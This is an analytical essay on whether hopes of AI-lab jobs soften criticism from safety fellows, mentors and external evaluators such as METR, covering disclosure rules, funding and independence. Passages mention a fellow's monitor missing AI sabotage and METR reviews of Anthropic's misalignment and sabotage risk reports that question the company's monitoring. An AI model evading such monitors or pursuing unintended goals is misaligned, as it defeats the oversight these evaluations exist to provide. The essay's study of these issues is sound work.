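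The website displayed 92 names at launch, and hardly any of them could be auditioning for a safety team. Eleven are emeritus professors. Others are novelists, campaigners, company founders and mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. Several know safety research well, including MIRI president Nate Soares, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. The most junior academics appear to be two assistant professors, David Krueger and Stephen Casper. None of the 92 is listed as a student, a fellow or a research engineer.

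We would expect this if people who want lab jobs stay quiet, but also if hundreds of students had signed, because organisers put famous names first. There doesn't seem to be a breakdown of the other 900 or so signatories. Even a complete list might not show how many could plausibly apply to a lab, since the form requires a full name but not a job title or affiliation. It would also leave out anyone who would sign only anonymously.

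Some signers may have had the opposite incentive. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, so he could benefit if Anthropic's reputation suffered. The charges could still be right, as could praise from someone who wants a job at Anthropic.

An earlier statement makes the signatures more informative. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. The signers publicly took a radical position, but the statement named no company.

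One could check how many of the safety researchers who signed in 2025 also signed in 2026. If 30% of the senior researchers did but only 10% of the fellows and students, one explanation would be that fellows and students were more reluctant to sign something that names a possible employer. Fellows may also have more friends at Anthropic, so it would help to ask them separate questions about their friends and their career plans.

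### What lab employees will sign

Employees have more to lose than applicants, but many have signed statements about the dangers of AI. In July 2026, staff at frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 signatories worked at companies building frontier models. A copy of the list made on the day of publication, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) were anonymous.

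Those 267 people signed the letter anonymously, although Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had also signed it. Anthropic's staff had especially little reason to fear that their current employer would object. Some signatories may have wanted to avoid online abuse or keep their names off the internet, and others may have worried about how a future employer would react. The letter doesn't criticise any particular lab, so we can't infer how many people would want anonymity if it did. But offering anonymity probably mattered, since the list could have been almost a quarter shorter without it.

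Far fewer employees had supported the 2025 call for a prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them corporate leaders. But the July letter asked for much less. One Google researcher signed it even though he thought an attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, because he wanted any such attempt to be well planned. AI had also advanced a great deal in the nine months between the two statements. These differences could also explain the rise in support, so it doesn't show that employees speak up when their bosses do.

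The July letter shows that some employees will criticise their employer under their own names. Swante Scholz of Google wrote in a public comment that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee. In September he resigned publicly and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

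Carlsmith signed by name too. Before joining Anthropic, he spent some time agreeing on what he could publish. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally keeps its communications team updated on what he plans to write. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that being unable to do the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He was in a good position to ask for such terms because he had published his main views on AI over seven years at a major grantmaker. A fellow who has just finished her first paper probably isn't in that position, and she may decide to be careful long before anyone at a lab asks her to.

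### Criticism that can win a job

Much of a lab safety researcher's job is to criticise the lab's own methods. On the July list, Evan Hubinger's job title at Anthropic is "Alignment Stress-Testing Lead", and a colleague leads work on automated red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. An outsider who breaks a lab's safeguard has shown she can do this work.

Joshua Engels co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, whose negative results contributed to Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. By July 2026 he was a research scientist at Google. The criticism evidently didn't stop the company from hiring him, and it may well have helped. But two of his co-authors worked on the lab's interpretability team, so they could see for themselves that he was fair and good at his job. The paper also criticized a technique that many groups used.

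Accusing a company's leaders of recklessness is different because no experiment can show whether Anthropic is making a "reckless attempt to amass power". The lab therefore has no easy way to tell a fair critic from a hostile one. In the earlier example, that is the difference between an 80% and a 55% chance of seeming fair. The lab is also unlikely to confirm an accusation against itself.

Some accusations about a lab's conduct are easy to check. For example, anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy to see whether it dropped a commitment to pause. Reporting a dropped commitment could still hurt an applicant more than reporting a broken safeguard. A safety team can fix the safeguard and thank her for finding it, but it would have to persuade management to restore the commitment, and hiring her might look like taking sides.

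If the hope of a lab job softens criticism, it probably does so mostly for claims about what labs promise and how they behave. The people best able to make those claims often have the technical skills that labs hire for. A campaigner can say that a company's safety claims are false, but testing them usually takes someone like Ruta.

Her draft contained both kinds of criticism. Any lab's safety team would want to know about the sabotage her monitor missed, but naming the lab in the abstract also raised the question of whether its public claim was true. Her mentor's objection was fair, and an appendix was a reasonable place for the comparison. But the edit moved the material that might embarrass the lab to the back of the paper, while the material most likely to get her hired stayed at the front.

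## Can outside organisations stay independent of the labs that hire their people?

A nonprofit ran Ruta's fellowship, but for four months the person with the most influence over her work was her mentor, a lab employee. He picked her, talked her out of her first question, and can now advise his lab on whether to hire her. Nonprofit programmes rely on such mentors because many of the field's strongest researchers work at labs. The programmes also have reason to be pleased when a lab hires their fellows, and those that aim for this have little reason to discourage auditioning. MATS said in 2024 that helping researchers join lab safety teams was generally good, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI when it tells applicants where alumni work.

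### Mentors who rate the people they may hire

When a critic suggested in 2024 that MATS fellows might want lab jobs for the money and prestige, MATS replied that its mentors had rated fellows' commitment to reducing AI risk at a median of 8 out of 10. A score of 5 meant a fellow was partly motivated by the risks but might drop the work if it became too inconvenient. Another reader objected that many of these mentors worked at labs or closely with them, so they had made the same choice that worried the critic.

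MATS answered with the comparison described earlier, in which fellows rated 5 or lower were more than twice as likely as the rest to have a lab mentor. Lab mentors gave an average rating of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. MATS attributed the gap to both stricter judging by lab mentors and less committed fellows. The objector thought lower commitment was much more likely to be the explanation, and guessed that lab mentors were, if anything, less discerning than other mentors.

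The numbers are too small to settle this. If about 18 of the 56 fellows had lab mentors, at least five of the eight low scorers would have lab mentors by chance about 6% of the time. The gap also shrinks to 22% against 10% when each mentor counts equally, so a few lab mentors with several low-rated fellows may explain part of it.

If lab mentors are stricter, their references help labs screen out people who only want the job. If they attract more careerists, auditioning is probably most common among their fellows. A second rating from someone who didn't know where the mentor worked would help distinguish these explanations. It wouldn't answer the objector's broader point that lab researchers care about doing good but are badly placed to judge whether working at a lab does good, because their jobs depend on believing it does.

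### When senior people leave

Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that examined the beliefs behind the organisation's AI grants. He wanted the staff's reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted them could follow it and point out mistakes. When he left for Anthropic, the field lost someone who had been paid for almost seven years to think about AI companies from the outside.

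Carlsmith expected Anthropic to be a distinctive and perhaps closed intellectual environment. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, or see his shares lose value. A reader asked why he was taking shares at all, since his work on Claude's character might one day give him reason to say that the company should stop training or releasing a model.

His departure is poor evidence of an audition effect. Much of his earlier work was long, philosophical and about systems that didn't exist yet, nearly the opposite of what the labs ask for in their job adverts. His hiring might even encourage a few outsiders to write that kind of work. His departure is better evidence that secure funding outside the labs can support independent work but fail to keep the researcher.

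Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces Open Philanthropy's links to METR. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, and used to employ several prominent METR staff.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. Karnofsky was one of its four main authors. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with a review by METR, whose parent organisation Karnofsky's former employer had helped to fund. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods wouldn't hold up if a company tried to game the review.

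Open Philanthropy, under its new name, funded a programme at RAND through which METR received $10 million. Gyges also suspects that this money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. METR now has many other donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. These ties of money and friendship could make METR gentler with Anthropic even if nobody at METR wanted a job there.

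### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews are a partial test of whether such ties matter. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

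They criticised the argument itself, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubting that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to block the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but did not change its conclusions. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May, when it judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk from models automating research (METR, 2026).

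In November METR published a further review, along with a much deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews make it hard to believe that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic to criticise it. But most of the criticism is about evidence and methods. A lab's safety team can use that kind of criticism, and it may even help the critic get hired. METR agreed with Anthropic both times in the autumn on the question that matters most to the company, whether its models were dangerous. METR may be right, but readers can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent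 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its overall conclusions.

Patent examiners favoured future employers in an office where supervisors mostly approved their decisions without checking them closely. Redaction puts METR's readers in much the same position, because they cannot fully check the evaluators' work, however honest the evaluators are.

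The November work followed a change in METR's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, so roughly a sixth of them now work inside one of the companies METR assesses. If Anthropic hired two of the six, METR would lose a third of the team that knows the company best.

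Gyges thinks METR was never meaningfully independent. METR has said that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares an office, Constellation, with lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she audits would normally have to stand aside. The comparison fairly describes METR's ties, but METR's reviews are more critical than one would expect from a captured auditor. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave.

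### Conflict rules and the next job

Most rules for evaluators cover the money an organisation receives. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier labs, though it accepts large amounts of free model use, which Gyges considers a gift worth millions of dollars. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate, but refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from those companies.

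Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government money would be better. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that labs pay into a common fund for assessments. This would make evaluators less dependent on a single client, but it wouldn't reduce the audition effect, because someone whose employer takes no money from Anthropic can still want a job there. Accenture's consultants may feel pressure to please Anthropic as a client but have less interest in joining an alignment team.

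Rules about individuals are weaker on future jobs. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, bases its own principles on it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's employment check covers only people who work for the evaluated company or a direct competitor while evaluating it. An evaluator who left the company a month ago, or who has a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no.

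One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR still recorded that nobody was working for both organisations. Bak-Coleman rightly presents this as a loophole in use, though his source is METR's own list of disclosures. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, and in this case readers learned more from the disclosure than they would have from the checklist.

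It is unclear how much the disclosure should worry anyone. In its companion review, the team said Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, a finding unlikely to please a future employer. But readers don't know which parts this evaluator worked on or whether a colleague would have been more critical. Apollo's rule would be stricter if it covered this situation, since it removes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation. A written offer of salary and shares should surely count as a financial interest, though the hope of an offer probably wouldn't.

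### More mentors who don't work on lab problems

The simplest way to weaken the influence of lab hiring on which problems fellows choose is to offer them different mentors. The critic in the 2024 exchange wanted MATS to move towards ERA's mix, in which governance and technical governance took most of the places. Programmes choose mentors before fellows, so changing the mentors would certainly change what a cohort studies. It might also produce more people who examine labs' promises and behaviour, the subjects on which job-seekers seem most likely to hold back.

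MATS replied that it couldn't find the mentors. It had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. After writing to 25 more researchers, it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. MATS suspected that other fellowships had already recruited most of the good candidates, and that some researchers didn't want to be associated with its part of the AI safety community.

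MATS also asked whether there were enough junior policy jobs to justify training more people for them. A shortage could affect independence too, because a governance fellow who can't find a policy job may apply to a lab and then have the same reasons for caution as other applicants. Nobody has compared what ERA's and MATS's fellows went on to publish about the labs, so the evidence shows only that this remedy changes research topics.

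### Better jobs outside the labs

If an outside job is nearly as good as a lab job, a researcher loses little by annoying a lab. In the earlier model, if an offer from METR cut the lab job's advantage from 10 units to 3, the extra value an obscure project needs would fall from 1.0 to 0.3.

METR pays well partly because it has to compete with the labs for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that checking the labs' increasingly complex safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work at a lab. She also said that METR hadn't accepted payment from labs for its evaluations, which leaves donors to cover the salaries. At the middle of METR's advertised salary range, ten more evaluators would cost about $4 million a year. The field can afford that, as one funder has spent over $205 million since January 2024.

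Higher pay should mostly help with criticism. Indirect evidence for this comes from patent examiners, who favoured their future employers more when private firms were hiring strongly. Higher pay would do less for Ruta's theoretical question, because METR also wants people who can run experiments on current models. It also doesn't stop people moving between METR and the labs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then helped with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Joshua Engels, a research scientist at Google in July, is now on METR's staff page. Such hires bring knowledge that METR needs, and they also give colleagues a close view of lab careers and friends to ask about them.

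Funding people to start new organisations could create more employers. In the 2024 exchange, the critic suggested that $300,000 would pay for a team of three for about nine months, including computing. MATS thought the figure reasonable, if a little low, but doubted that it was easy to raise, because many alumni had struggled to fund new organisations. The $300,000 comes to about $11,000 per person per month, while an Anthropic alignment researcher earns at least $29,000 a month in salary alone.

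A new organisation whose founders don't hope for lab jobs may still come to depend on labs for investment or contracts. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, the interpretability company, in 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, which also include Apollo and METR, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by Mowshowitz (2026). Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't rule out the arrangement because of it.

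### Longer grants

Someone with a new research agenda suffers most from short-term funding, because she is judged on one or two results that few people can evaluate. With more time, she can produce several. Using the invented numbers from the earlier model, suppose a researcher is one unit below the hiring bar, each result gives the lab an independent measure of her ability, and she values the job at 10 units.

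| Results before the lab decides | Chance of job, legible agenda | Chance of job, obscure agenda | Extra value the obscure agenda needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 14% | 8% | 0.7 |
| 8 | 15% | 11% | 0.4 |

The last column covers the whole period, so with eight results the obscure agenda needs only about 0.05 units of extra value per result. A long grant therefore reduces the pull towards legible problems and methods, even for someone who still wants a lab job afterwards. This holds only if the lab reads all eight results and they aren't all unclear to the lab for the same reason, such as mathematics that no one there can follow.

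The benefit of secure funding disappears if the researcher has to reapply every year, since each renewal is another audition, for the funder instead of a lab. Deciding on renewals at least a year before the money runs out would help. Carlsmith's seven years at Open Philanthropy are an encouraging example of what such security can produce, but he is one unusually able person. A funder could learn much more by randomly assigning similar applicants one-year or four-year grants, then comparing what they work on.

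### Disclosure and waiting periods

Disclosing job talks takes little effort and directly addresses criticism. Bak-Coleman cites the journal PNAS, which treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before submission. A similar rule would have covered Cunningham's time at OpenAI. To cover future jobs, evaluators would also need to disclose whether anyone on the evaluation has applied to the company, discussed a job there or received an offer.

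Such a rule takes effect late, because by the time an evaluator is in talks with a lab, she may have spent years being careful about what she writes. Asking everyone whether they would like to work at a lab wouldn't help much either, since so many fellows would say yes that readers would learn almost nothing. Some people would also hide real talks from their current employer. They might be more willing to tell one person in confidence, who could move them to a different evaluation. Two American heart associations have a milder rule, which lets a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

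When an evaluator joins a company she assessed, organisations could also update their old reports to say so. This would take almost no effort and would gradually build the record researchers need to check whether evaluators are more lenient towards companies that later hire them.

A waiting period would go further and bar evaluators from joining a lab for, say, a year after assessing it. The evidence from government is mixed. SEC lawyers stepped up enforcement when a one-year restriction began to apply to them, but in the simulation by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, better checks reduced leniency far more than a longer restriction did. This suggests that, for METR, giving a second team access to the redacted evidence would work better than a longer ban.

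The small number of labs makes a ban awkward to design. If it covered only the lab an evaluator had just assessed, she could still audition for the others. If it covered every company in METR's spring report, it would rule out most of the jobs that suit her skills, and METR already struggles to compete for staff. A ban would make no sense for fellows, because labs run or support fellowships partly to hire from them.

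### Why better references could strengthen the audition

Employers who find mentors' praise hard to compare would like a standard reference in which every mentor scores fellows on the same questions. This could be fairer to fellows whose mentors aren't well known, but it would also give fellows more reason to please their mentors. In the career-concerns model, the effort someone puts into impressing an employer rises with λ, the weight the employer gives to what it sees. If a standard form cut the noise in a mentor's rating from 2 to 0.5, λ would rise from 0.33 to 0.67, and a fellow would put twice as much effort into getting a good rating.

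Some of that effort would go into better research, but the rest could go into agreeing with the mentor's taste or moving an awkward comparison to an appendix. At present, a mentor's private opinion carries most weight with people who know him. If every lab could read that opinion on a form, a fellow who had annoyed one lab employee would find it harder to start again elsewhere. Questions about commitment would be especially risky, given how little anyone could conclude from MATS's ratings.

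A short work trial is a better option. METR pays candidates for take-home tests and usually for about two days of work in person. If a lab did the same for any promising applicant, a theorist could spend her fellowship on theorems and show at the end that she can code. But two days, though enough for a small experiment, is far too short to show that someone can develop a new research agenda, so a lab that relied on trials would favour quick empirical workers even more than it does now. The theorist would also need an invitation, which labs may base on applicants' projects.

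The six METR staff at Anthropic are, in effect, on a much longer trial. Anthropic can watch them work with its own tools and data for months, which is better evidence of ability than a reference. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on labs from non-public information, so much of what they say about Anthropic will reach only Anthropic and a few colleagues. The placement is an excellent audition for evaluators who want a job at Anthropic, and it might lead others to want one.
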